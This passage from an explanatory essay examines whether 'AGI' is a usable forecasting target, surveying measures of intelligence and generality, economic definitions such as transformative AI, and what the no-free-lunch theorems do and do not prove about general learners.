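to the total. The full formula averages this over the possible courses of training, according to their probability, and then over all the tasks in the scope. A course of training that fails to produce the required skill contributes nothing.

Like Legg and Hutter's measure, the last three quantities use the idea of shortest programs. Suppose the shortest program that performs a task well enough is 1,000 bits long.

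- Priors are the share of that program already contained in the system before training. If someone who had the untrained system would need only 800 further bits to specify the program, priors are 0.2.
- Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives during training, on the same scale. Information that a slow learner fails to absorb counts again when it is repeated.
- Generalization difficulty is the share still missing after one takes into account both the untrained system and the shortest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If 600 bits are missing, it is 0.6.

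A system that reaches the required skill with 0.4 units of experience gets 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4) = 1, before multiplying by value and skill. One that needs 1.0 units gets 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5.

Generalization difficulty is hard to reconcile with Occam's razor. Suppose a learner sees that the point −0.75 on a line has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule is that only positive numbers are true. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", that rule fails, while a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Chollet concludes that a learner preparing for an uncertain future has to keep information it didn't need to account for past data.

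He is at least open about the choices his formula depends on. Someone must decide which tasks are in scope, how much skill is enough and what each task is worth, and he describes these values as subjective. The formula also inherits the problem that nobody can compute the length of the shortest program. As a practical substitute, he designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC, the ancestor of ARC-AGI-3. The puzzles are supposed to require only knowledge that people have from birth, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry. Psychologists have not settled what that knowledge is, so giving every test-taker a fair start depends on assuming that a particular theory of infant minds is right.

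*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. An experienced surgeon who has become slow to learn new things is still a good surgeon. Similarly, a model that needed most of the internet to learn its skills might score poorly on Chollet's measure and still do a large share of the world's office work. Forecasts of AI's economic effects should therefore focus mainly on its skills, though learning efficiency matters more for predicting whether AI will cope with jobs that do not exist yet.

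### Capability and generality as separate quantities

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) distinguish the difficulty of the tasks a system can solve from how evenly its ability is spread across tasks. They call a system fully general if it solves every task up to some level of difficulty, however low, so a modest assistant that reliably does all the easy tasks would qualify.

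To apply the measure, a tester gives every task a difficulty *h* and plots *ψ*(*h*), the proportion of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves. Capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. The tester then calculates *M*, the area under the curve *h* × *ψ*(*h*), which is larger when the successes are on harder tasks. The spread is *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), and generality is 1/*S*.

Suppose task difficulty runs from 0 to 10 and every domain has the same mix of easy and hard tasks. System A solves every task below difficulty 5, in all domains, and none above it. System B solves every task in half the domains and none in the rest. Each system solves half of all tasks.

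| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion solved, *ψ*(*h*) | 1 up to difficulty 5, then 0 | ½ at every difficulty |
| Capability, Ψ | 5 | 5 |
| *M* | 12.5 | 25 |
| Spread, *S* | √(25 − 25) = 0 | √(50 − 25) = 5 |
| Generality, 1/*S* | infinite | 0.2 |
| Normalized generality | +1 | 0 |

The normalized version runs from −1, for a system that solves only the hardest tasks, to +1. The measure captures a real difference between A and B, which have the same average score.

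It also offers a reply to the argument that finite resources favour specialists. If easy and hard situations are equally common and equally rewarding, a species with limited brainpower does better to handle two easy ones than one hard one, so scarcity encourages breadth at a low level. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that rewards are rarely equal, and that a drug company will pay far more for one accurate protein structure than for many easy tasks.

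The measure applies to a single individual, whereas psychologists extract the general factor from the scores of a whole population. When 496 people attempted 23 mazes, no single factor explained more than 12.3 percent of the variation in their results. Yet some people were very general because they consistently solved the easier mazes before failing at the harder ones. In a test on letter sequences, two programs built around arithmetic progressions did very well overall but were less general than most humans, because they missed some simple sequences that followed another kind of pattern.

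The formula does not take domains into account. System B, a specialist, gets a normalized score of 0, and so does an unreliable generalist that works in every domain but succeeds at random half the time. A user would want to know which kind of system they had.

The ranking also depends on the difficulty scale. Testers sometimes call a task easy because most systems can solve it. If most of the systems resemble B, the tasks in B's domains might have difficulties from 0 to 5 and all other tasks from 5 to 10. B would then have a spread of 0 and be perfectly general. A would solve the tasks from 0 to 2.5 and from 5 to 7.5, for a spread of about 3.5, so the ranking would reverse even though neither system had changed.

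Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer scales based on the tasks themselves, such as the number of items to remember, because these do not depend on who else takes the test. But there may be several such scales, and the choice between them can change which system counts as the most general. They compared 419 programs that identify species of iris from measurements of the flowers. When they measured difficulty by how many of the most similar flowers belonged to another species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they measured it by how many steps a decision tree needed to classify the flower, the most general program was a support vector machine.

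In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) build on this work to argue that AI researchers should measure generality instead of intelligence. They define a model's generality as its expected performance over a distribution of tasks. An engineer who wants a robot to play handball, badminton and polo can test it at all three without believing in an underlying "athletic intelligence". This is a sensible way to evaluate a product, but somebody has to choose the distribution, and an average over known sports is little help in predicting whether the robot will be any good at tennis. That prediction requires some reason to think the sports have something in common, and Dhar and colleagues leave out that part of Yudkowsky's argument.

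### The claim that AGI is already here

If generality comes in degrees, one can reasonably say that machines already have enough of it, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did in 2023. Agüera y Arcas now suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system which masters it gains access to a much broader range of abilities. Musser points out that human brains work differently, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. They can also use other programs where they are weak, though a sceptic might credit some of the resulting breadth to the whole collection of tools.

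Chen, Belkin and two colleagues, who work in philosophy, computer science and linguistics, reached a similar conclusion about more recent models in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their thesis that, by reasonable standards, "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent." They assume that humans have general intelligence, so their argument does not address LeCun's view that nobody does.

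Chen and colleagues propose to judge machines as we judge people, by accumulating evidence. According to Johnson, a writer at UC San Diego, they distinguish three levels. A system at the lowest level can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. An expert-level system wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and shows competent creative and practical reasoning. A superhuman system must make revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues consider the first two levels met and the third unnecessary for general intelligence, since few humans reach it. They are surely right about the third, and the same objection applies to Hassabis's Einstein Test.

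The weaker step is judging machines the same way as people. We infer broad ability from a person's medal because we know roughly how people acquire such skills, as Chollet argued about chess, but a machine might have won its medal through intensive training on similar problems. The inference becomes more convincing as the machine succeeds in more unrelated fields, because separate training for each becomes a less plausible explanation. But a list of impressive successes omits the easy tasks that the same system fails, and those failures count heavily in Hernández-Orallo's measure.

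Other AGI researchers object to the broader claim. Bach complains about how much today's models have to read, which is close to Chollet's criterion. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. A system that could do whatever Goertzel can do would be impressively broad, so his remark is a better objection to calling Astra creative than to calling it general.

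### When the choice of weights matters

Comparisons of generality aren't necessarily arbitrary, even though every measure here requires somebody to choose tasks, weights or a scale of difficulty. Suppose two systems score *a* and *b* on each task, and each task has a weight *w*. The difference between their totals is the sum of *w* × (*a* − *b*). If one system does at least as well on every task and better on some, it has the higher total under any positive weights. Either system can come out ahead, depending on the weights, when each does better on at least one task.

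Humans and chimpanzees are close to the first case. A chimpanzee climbs better, but only someone who gave climbing extreme weight would rank it as the broader learner. Yudkowsky's comparison therefore holds even without an agreed scale.

People and current AI systems are in the second case. If a machine scores 0.9 at programming and 0.1 at cooking, and a person scores 0.5 and 0.6, the machine is ahead only if programming has more than about 56 percent of the weight. Two people who weight the skills differently can agree on all four scores and still disagree about whether the machine has reached human level. If its cooking improves slowly, they may disagree for years.

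The disagreement ends once the machine is better at both. So a forecaster could give one date for when machines are first ahead of people under some reasonable weighting, and another for when they are first ahead under every reasonable weighting.

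## The view that AGI is a label for many separate things

A forecaster who gives two dates for when machines will surpass people is no longer treating AGI as a single event. Those who think AGI is a label for many separate things would go further and drop the term from forecasts.

People who see AGI as a label for many separate things can still believe that AI will become very capable. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, holds a version of this view, but according to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, he foresees chief executives being able to hand AI systems most of the big decisions in running a company. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, wants people to prepare for a world with extremely advanced AI, and thinks the word "AGI" now makes that harder.

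### The illusion of consensus

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argued that the familiarity of the word hides disagreement. Two researchers who both say they are working towards AGI may assume they share a goal, and so never discuss what it should be. They count eight senses of "generality" in machine learning alone, including the variety of tasks a system does, the variety of data it accepts, success on data absent from its training, and performance that people find surprising. A model that learns to accept images as well as text becomes more general in one of these senses, but not necessarily in the others.

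More testing may not settle such disagreements. In 2023 a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the two sides of the dispute that followed largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that competent speakers would argue forever about certain words, such as "art", because these words praise a thing as well as describe it. The paper borrows this idea, which applies to "intelligent" because that word is also a compliment.

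Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that definitions of AGI contain value judgments that look like technical choices. OpenAI's charter, for example, counts only "economically valuable" work. A nurse's paid work is therefore relevant to whether AGI has arrived, but the same care given free to an elderly parent may not be. A company can have good reasons for defining AGI this way, but those reasons do not come from studying intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the same criticism of universal intelligence, less convincingly. Legg and Hutter had to choose how to weight environments, but it is hard to see what political or ethical cause a preference for short programs would serve.

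Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think contested words can still be useful. Arguments about the meaning of "privacy", for example, help the concept keep up with new technology. They want AI researchers to name specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. They doubt that a better definition of AGI would be enough, because people usually adopt AGI as a goal out of a desire for one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word has gathered too much hype for a careful definition to undo. They admit that they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids these problems.

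Most of this is an argument against AGI as a goal, but it can still be easy to tell when a bad goal has been met. Constructing the world's tallest building would be a foolish aim for architecture as a whole, though anyone can look up when a building became the tallest. The problem for forecasters is that "AGI" is ambiguous. Stating a definition fixes this for readers who remember it, but many will see only "AGI by 2030" in a headline and supply their own meaning.

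Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, are more hostile. They call AGI a "vague signifier" that lets executives promise abundance and escape accountability for the money they take. Promoters may well profit from the vagueness, but that does not determine what the technology can do. Hanna and Bender also described chatbots as proficient at one thing, predicting words. That description is hard to reconcile with the range of tasks that models such as Astra now perform.

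### Why AGI might not be a milestone

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more specific argument in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* in May 2025. They wrote that the atomic bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because nobody could miss the explosion and the bomb changed the world at once. They expect AGI to have neither property.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds to explain why nobody will be able to tell when it has arrived. Some definitions refer to behaviour on tests, but developers can build systems that do well on the tests without being useful elsewhere. Others refer to a system's internals, such as whether it understands causes or makes plans as people do. Internals are hard to observe, and AI may transform the economy long before it resembles a human mind. The remaining definitions refer to effects on the world, which Narayanan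 and Kapoor care about most. But these effects depend on more than the AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society allows it to run large experiments on people, which a laboratory test of the system can't show. They think people could only say in retrospect that a system had been AGI.

They argue that the economic impact would not be immediate because new technologies spread slowly. Before a new ability affects the economy, companies have to build products around it, retrain staff and reorganize, and legislators may have to change the law. This took decades with electricity and computers.

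Radiology illustrates the gap between an ability and its economic effect. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of certified radiologists, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. Yet the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 percent in ten years, an economist told Fortune (2026). Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists* summarizes figures from the Works in Progress article that suggest some reasons. Radiologists spend only 36 percent of their time interpreting images, and models can lose up to 20 percentage points of accuracy when they move to a different hospital. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had said that people should stop training radiologists, later said he had meant only image analysis. His defence is fair, but it means that forecasting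 a skill is different from forecasting what will happen to a job.

CheXNet is a narrow program, though. A system that could also talk to patients, teach trainees and do the paperwork would remove one of the main reasons radiologists kept their jobs, so their experience is weaker evidence about broad AI than about AI that reads scans.

The September 2026 claims support Narayanan and Kapoor on observability, since people who could all try Astra still disagreed about whether it was AGI. They base their forecast of slow impact on earlier technologies, and it could be wrong if AI can do much of the work of helping companies adopt it. They answer fears of a sudden loss of control by separating capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is how far people let it act on the world. They argue that people can limit an AI's power however capable it becomes. But they accept that AI might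 start to improve itself without limit and cause sudden changes, and they want early warning of that. They therefore leave room for milestones in AI, but they deny that "AGI" names this one, because a system might meet a definition of AGI while being far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without meeting the definition.

### Defining the target by its economic effects

One alternative is to forecast what AI will do to the world and leave open what kind of mind does it. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced the term "transformative AI" for this purpose at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Roughly, it means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

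- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a change.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the change, for instance as a surveillance technology or an autonomous weapon.

AI could therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities. A system that greatly sped up one crucial science would qualify even if it could do nothing else.

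Tying the list of jobs to 2016 was a good idea. People move to new tasks as machines take over old ones, so what counts as "most valuable work" keeps changing. A fixed list avoids this problem, much as a price index uses a fixed basket of goods. But the detailed version is mostly about what AI can do, while the rough one requires the upheaval to have happened, and Karnofsky acknowledged that neither strictly implies the other. If adoption is slow, AI could satisfy the detailed version decades before the rough one.

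The new term also created an illusion of consensus. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. He suspected they were thinking of the "fourth industrial revolution" of business talk, a far smaller change. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four later definitions and judged them all somewhat ambiguous.

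Another effect-based target is the point at which people are no longer worth hiring. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has compared general intelligence to phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, because she thinks both are outdated scientific ideas that refer to nothing real. 4 gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* replies that AGI can still make sense as a product. It compares AGI to the word processor, a bundle of functions that changed what secretaries do even though the term doesn't name a natural kind of ability either. On this account, AGI would be a technology that covers enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* proposes a similar test, which an AI passes if an employer would prefer it to a human for almost any job. Todd judged in 2026 that AI clearly had not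 passed.

A hiring test depends on prices as well as abilities. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines AGI as knowing how to do all valuable work given enough computing power (compute). All this work could then be automated, but automating it might not be worthwhile. Suppose replacing an hour of a person's work takes *α* units of compute at a price of *p* each, and the hourly wage is *w*. The machine is cheaper when *αp* < *w*. If *α* is 100 and *p* is 50 cents, the machine costs $50 an hour, and a person who charges $30 keeps the job. If the price of compute halves, the machine costs $25 and replaces the person, unless the person accepts less than that.

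In Restrepo's model wages do adjust, so people can keep working. Their pay cannot exceed the cost of the compute that would replace them, and their share of income shrinks towards zero as compute grows. If AI can profitably do some of every kind of work, and the economy has nine times the compute needed to replace all human workers, workers receive 10 percent of income. A forecaster waiting for the day when nobody is worth hiring might wait forever in such an economy, even though AGI in Restrepo's sense had already arrived.

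Legal services show that a target defined by AI's effects depends on more than what AI can do. Suppose the target is that AI does most of the work for which clients now pay lawyers. Nobody has to define intelligence to check this, and law firms' accounts would supply much of the evidence. But *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) notes that even if a model can do all the work well, rules against the unauthorized practice of law may still prevent consumers from using it. Adoption may also fail to lower bills, because legal disputes have two sides. If AI cuts the cost of drafting a court document from $1,000 to $100 and each side responds by filing ten times as many, the client pays as much as before. Someone also has to read all these documents, and *YLS AI policy and the legal system* (Curl) lists human speed among the limits on what AI can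 gain. A will has no opposing side, and Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to make wills cheaper, as they explained in AI as Normal Technology.

The same model could therefore meet the target in one country and miss it in another, and a legislature could change the date it is met by years without any change in the AI. This makes the target a poor measure of progress in AI, though it is acceptable in a forecast for someone deciding whether to go to law school, who needs to know about adoption and regulation anyway.

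Some effects are also hard to measure. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2025) describes research by Coyle and Poquiz on how GDP statistics miss free digital goods and improvements in personalized services. A large change could therefore happen without fully appearing in the figures a forecaster tracks.

### Naming the capability

Toner advises naming the development that would change everything and explaining why it would. She suggests several candidates. AI that fully automates AI research could make AI's abilities grow explosively. AI that adapts as well as people do could cause massive and permanent job losses, because workers could not avoid them by learning something new. Self-sufficient AI could dispense with humans, because it would no longer need them to provide its energy or chips. Conscious AI might deserve moral consideration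 whatever its effect on jobs.

Any one of these worries might come true without the others, so a single AGI date would be a poor summary of all four. Some are easier to date than others. Self-sufficiency is fairly concrete, because it depends on whether machines can keep the power stations and chip factories running on their own. For "as adaptable as humans", forecasters again have to choose which tasks a system must learn and how quickly. Consciousness has no agreed test. Naming a capability makes clear what a forecast is about, but someone still has to write the conditions under which it comes true, as forecasters of specific milestones do.

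### When a vague term is good enough

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compared AGI to the Bay Area as a driving destination, which seems clear from far away but becomes vague on arrival. The comparison is a good defence of vague terms. A driver leaving Denver, more than a thousand miles away, can head for the Bay Area without choosing between San Francisco and San Jose, which are about fifty miles apart. People will disagree about exactly when the driver arrives, but the driver doesn't need to settle that to choose the right road.

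Toner similarly describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. She thinks the term worked well in the early 2000s, when every AI system was narrow and far from all of those ideas. But today's systems are past some definitions and well short of others. In Irving's analogy, "keep going to the Bay Area" is no longer useful advice because the driver has reached Fremont, where San Francisco is to the northwest and San Jose is to the south.

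The defence therefore works while the target is far away compared with the spread between its definitions. Suppose the easiest definition will come true ten years before the hardest. Fifty years before the easiest comes true, AGI is fifty to sixty years away, depending on the definition, and the difference hardly matters. Two years before, it is two to twelve years away. A driver can also look up how wide the Bay Area is, but nobody can look up how far apart the definitions of AGI are. Toner points out that the definitions might all have come true at about the same time if AI had progressed smoothly, say from mouse level to chimpanzee level to human level. Instead, its abilities are very uneven. By early 2026 some serious observers thought AGI had arrived and others thought it was at least a decade away, although part of that gap may come from different expectations about AI rather than different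 definitions.

Some decisions can be made without a precise definition. In 2016 Karnofsky compared transformative AI to developments that are nearly impossible to forecast, partly because the concept was vague. He still estimated at least a 10 percent chance of it within twenty years, which helped persuade him to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for his organisation. He would probably have made the same choice with a somewhat stricter or looser definition.

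In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, so the companies needed to know when AGI had begun. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the arrangement changed. A later agreement reportedly defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits, which is easier to check than the definition in OpenAI's charter but has little to do with generality. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they stopped tying the terms to AGI. Microsoft announced that its license would run through 2032 and that OpenAI's payments to it would run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

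## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

Goldfeder and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorems to support the specialist view. These theorems prove that all methods of learning or search perform equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally. A method that does better than its rivals on some problems therefore does worse on others. If that average were the right measure of generality, no system could be more general than any other, and forecasting when machines will reach a given level of generality would make no sense.

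### The theorem about learning

In supervised learning, a learner sees inputs with their correct labels, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and then guesses the labels of inputs it has not seen. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that a learner's success in some learning situations comes with an equal amount of failure in others. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved that for any two learners, as many problems favour one as favour the other, if each win counts in proportion to its size.

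Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, state a simple version. Let *X* be a finite set of inputs and *Y* a finite set of labels. A problem is a function that gives every input in *X* one correct label. The learner sees the correct labels of some inputs, and its error is the proportion of the other inputs that it labels wrongly. If every function from *X* to *Y* counts equally, then every learner has an average error of

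(|*Y*| − 1) / |*Y*|

where |*Y*| is the number of labels. That is 50 percent with two labels and 90 percent with ten, the same as for random guessing. Inputs the learner has already seen don't count, because it could get them right by memorizing them.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the result by counting. Suppose there are *n* inputs and *k* labels, and the learner has seen *m* of the inputs.

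- There are *k*ⁿ functions in total, because each input can have any of *k* labels.
- The examples fix *m* of the labels, which leaves *k*^(*n*−*m*) functions that fit everything the learner has seen.
- Now take any unseen input and suppose it has a particular label. The other *n* − *m* − 1 unseen inputs can still have any labels, so *k*^(*n*−*m*−1) of the remaining functions agree with that supposition.

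The last number is the same for every label, so any guess the learner makes is right for exactly 1/*k* of the remaining functions. This is true for every unseen input and every set of examples, so the average error is 1 − 1/*k*, as in the formula above.

A small example shows how much the theorems depend on weighting every possible function equally. Suppose there are three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, and the learner has seen that the first two are labeled 0. Only two of the eight possible functions still fit, one that labels the third input 0 and one that labels it 1.

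| Learner's guess for the third input | If the function is 0, 0, 0 | If it is 0, 0, 1 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, continuing the pattern | Right | Wrong | 50% | 75% |
| 1, breaking the pattern | Wrong | Right | 50% | 25% |

In the last column the constant function has three times the weight of the other, as it might in a world where patterns usually continue. The learner that guesses 0 does well there because its inductive bias suits that world. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions it makes in advance, which lead it to prefer some explanations of its data to others. The learner that guesses 1 also has an inductive bias, and would do better than the first if the weights were reversed. The two examples can't show which world the learner is in, because both functions fit them perfectly.

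Ebtekar and colleagues give a larger example, in which the inputs and labels are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to predict where 0 goes. Nearly everyone would answer 0, but about 288 quintillion functions fit the three examples, and equal numbers of them give each of the nineteen possible answers. One of these functions, the remainder when *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) is divided by 19, gives 9 when *x* is 0.

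Family size gives no reason to reject that function, because it belongs to both a large family and a small one. The large family is the 130,321 cubic formulas, which can fit almost any three points. There are only 361 straight-line formulas, so it is more impressive when one of them fits. But the strange function is also one of the 361 formulas that begin *x*³ − 4*x*², a family that looks contrived to us but is no larger than the family of straight lines.

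### What Wolpert takes the theorem to mean

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, denies that the theorems recommend an even average. He uses the average as a tool for studying uneven ones. If *P*(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*, a method's expected performance is

Σ *P*(*f*) × (performance on *f*)

where the sum runs over all problems. The world determines the probabilities, and the method determines how well it does on each problem. The method does well overall if the two are "aligned", so anyone who calls a learning method good is also making a claim about the world.

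Even standard scientific practice depends on such a claim. Developers often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, in which they train each method on part of their data and keep the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the rest. Wolpert imagines a scientist who uses anti-cross-validation and keeps the method that makes the most mistakes. This scientist does just as well on average when all problems are weighted equally. People still prefer cross-validation, and Wolpert infers that they are assuming something about which problems the world contains, though nobody has managed to state the assumption formally.

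Two methods with equal average performance can still differ in how they compare on individual problems. One may sometimes beat the other by a wide margin and never lose by as much, with many narrow losses offsetting its large wins. Wolpert speculates that this asymmetry might eventually help to justify cross-validation.

### The theorem about search

In a search problem there is a finite set of candidates, such as designs for a wing, and each has a score that the searcher can find out only by testing it. A search method is a rule for choosing the next untested candidate on the basis of the scores so far. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, considered every possible way of assigning a finite range of scores to the candidates. Choose any two methods *a* and *b*, any number of tests *m*, and any rule for grading a list of *m* scores, such as taking the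 best score in the list. For every grade *g*, they proved,

number of problems on which *a* earns *g* = number of problems on which *b* earns *g*

Averaged over all possible landscapes, a climber looking for the highest point therefore does no better by always walking uphill than by always walking downhill. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tests that any method needs to find a good enough candidate. If *n* of *N* candidates are good enough, the average is (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1). With 99 candidates, only one of which is good enough, that is 50 tests.

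All methods can also tie on a smaller set of problems. Igel and Toussaint credit Schuhmacher, Vose and Whitley with the exact condition for sets whose problems are all equally likely. All methods tie on such a set if and only if it is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the scores of any problem in the set among the candidates always gives a problem that is also in the set.

Suppose a prize is in one of three boxes, so there are three possible problems. Shuffling the contents of the boxes always produces one of these three problems, so the set is closed, and a searcher has to open two boxes on average to find the prize, whatever order they choose. Now suppose the prize is never in box 3. The set is no longer closed, because a shuffle could put the prize there. A searcher who opens box 1 and then box 2 now has to open 1.5 boxes on average, while one who starts with box 3 has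 to open 2.5.

Closed sets are rare. Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* gives a formula for counting them. With three candidates and two possible scores, 15 of the 255 sets of problems are closed. With eight candidates and the same two scores, only 511 of roughly 10⁷⁷ sets are closed. These numbers would be decisive only if the set of problems found in the world were chosen at random, and there is no reason to believe it was.

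Igel and Toussaint therefore argue that in most practical problems some candidates are neighbours, whose scores cannot differ by the largest possible amount. A baker who tries different oven temperatures can assume that one extra degree won't turn the best possible loaf into the worst. Shuffling the scores could put the best and worst side by side, so the baker's problems are not closed under permutation, and some ways of searching are better than others. *Optimization of Sums of Bivariate Functions* (2025) gives another example, problems whose score is a sum of parts that each depend on two variables. Choosing a seating plan is such a problem if the plan's success depends only on how well each pair of adjacent guests gets on.

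Igel and Toussaint prove that all search methods still tie on average when some problems are more common than others, as long as any two problems with the same scores in a different order are equally common. If the three boxes contain one prize more often than two, but every arrangement of the same number of prizes is equally likely, a searcher still has no reason to prefer any order. A method can gain an advantage only if some arrangements of the same scores are more likely than others and the method suits the more likely ones.

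### Why limited resources are a separate matter

Wolpert and Macready measure a method by the scores it finds in a given number of tests. They do not count running time, and their analysis does not depend on the kind of computer used. A searcher with unlimited time to think between tests would still tie with one that picked candidates at random.

The argument that a fixed budget favours specialists is separate from the no-free-lunch theorems, and it can apply even if the tasks are all useful and full of patterns. More computing power weakens this argument but does not affect the theorems. Evidence that real problems follow patterns undermines the use of the theorems against general intelligence, but the budget limit remains.

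### Real problems have patterns in common

An early reply to Schaffer, *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted the conservation law but argued that adding up performance in this way is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, find it absurd to assume we live in one. Under that assumption, even if every raven anyone has seen was black, the next is just as likely to be white or red.

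Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tried to measure how far real data are from random. They used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. For nearly all possible data, that program is not much shorter than the data. There are fewer than 2^(*L*+1) programs of at most *L* bits, and each produces at most one output. So fewer than 2^(*n*−*k*+1) of the 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits can have a program at least *k* bits shorter than the string, a share of less than 2^(1−*k*). When *k* is 20, that is less than one string in 500,000. An average that weights all problems equally is therefore almost entirely an average over data without any usable pattern.

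Any compression of a dataset gives an upper limit on its Kolmogorov complexity. Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels in real datasets. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 entries, each with one of two possible labels, so the labels take 10,000 bits to write out. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, a standard code can store each label in −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15, bits. The labels then take about 1,500 bits, plus the length of the model. If the model fits into 3,000 bits, the total is about 4,500 bits, and random labels would almost never compress that far.

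Most of the data tables tested compressed well, and so did two standard collections of labelled images. The results rule out, with extremely high confidence, the idea that these labels were drawn at random from all possible labels.

Real data could still have a different kind of pattern in every field, so that each field needed its own learner. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks, which were designed for images. Their design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related and that a shape means the same thing wherever it appears. The researchers converted tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links into images, turning each row into a picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring columns in a table have no special relationship, so the assumptions about images were no help, but the networks still predicted the labels well. A mathematical limit on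 their errors, based on how far the trained networks could be compressed, was close to their actual errors. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple solutions accounts for almost all of the networks' success.

This is good evidence that a learner designed for one field can be useful in very different fields, but it does not show that an image network is the best tool for predicting airline delays. People also compiled these datasets because they expected the labels to be predictable, so the datasets probably contain more pattern than a random sample of the world's problems would.

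Language models show the same bias towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + *i*) × *i*, and measured the probability that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, assigned to them. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas grew longer, and the bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. At least some of it comes from how engineers build the networks rather than from training on human writing, because untrained copies of the earlier model GPT-2, with random settings, also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than would occur by chance.

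People often cite the theorems to argue that an expert has to choose a suitable method for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that cross-validation could make that choice instead. With 20,000 held-back examples, a program could pick the best of 100 million models, and with more than 99 percent probability the winner's error rates on the held-back examples and on new ones would differ by less than 3.4 percentage points. This is compatible with the theorems because the two error rates can be close without being low. If the labels were random, for example, every model would get about half of both the held-back and the new examples wrong. Low error rates also require the data to have patterns that suit at least one of the models.

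### What justifies the preference for simplicity?

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute these findings, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why?" Answering that simple explanations have worked well so far assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is the very thing in question. David Hume raised this objection to such reasoning in the eighteenth century, and Ebtekar and colleagues turn it into a no-free-lunch theorem about learning to learn.

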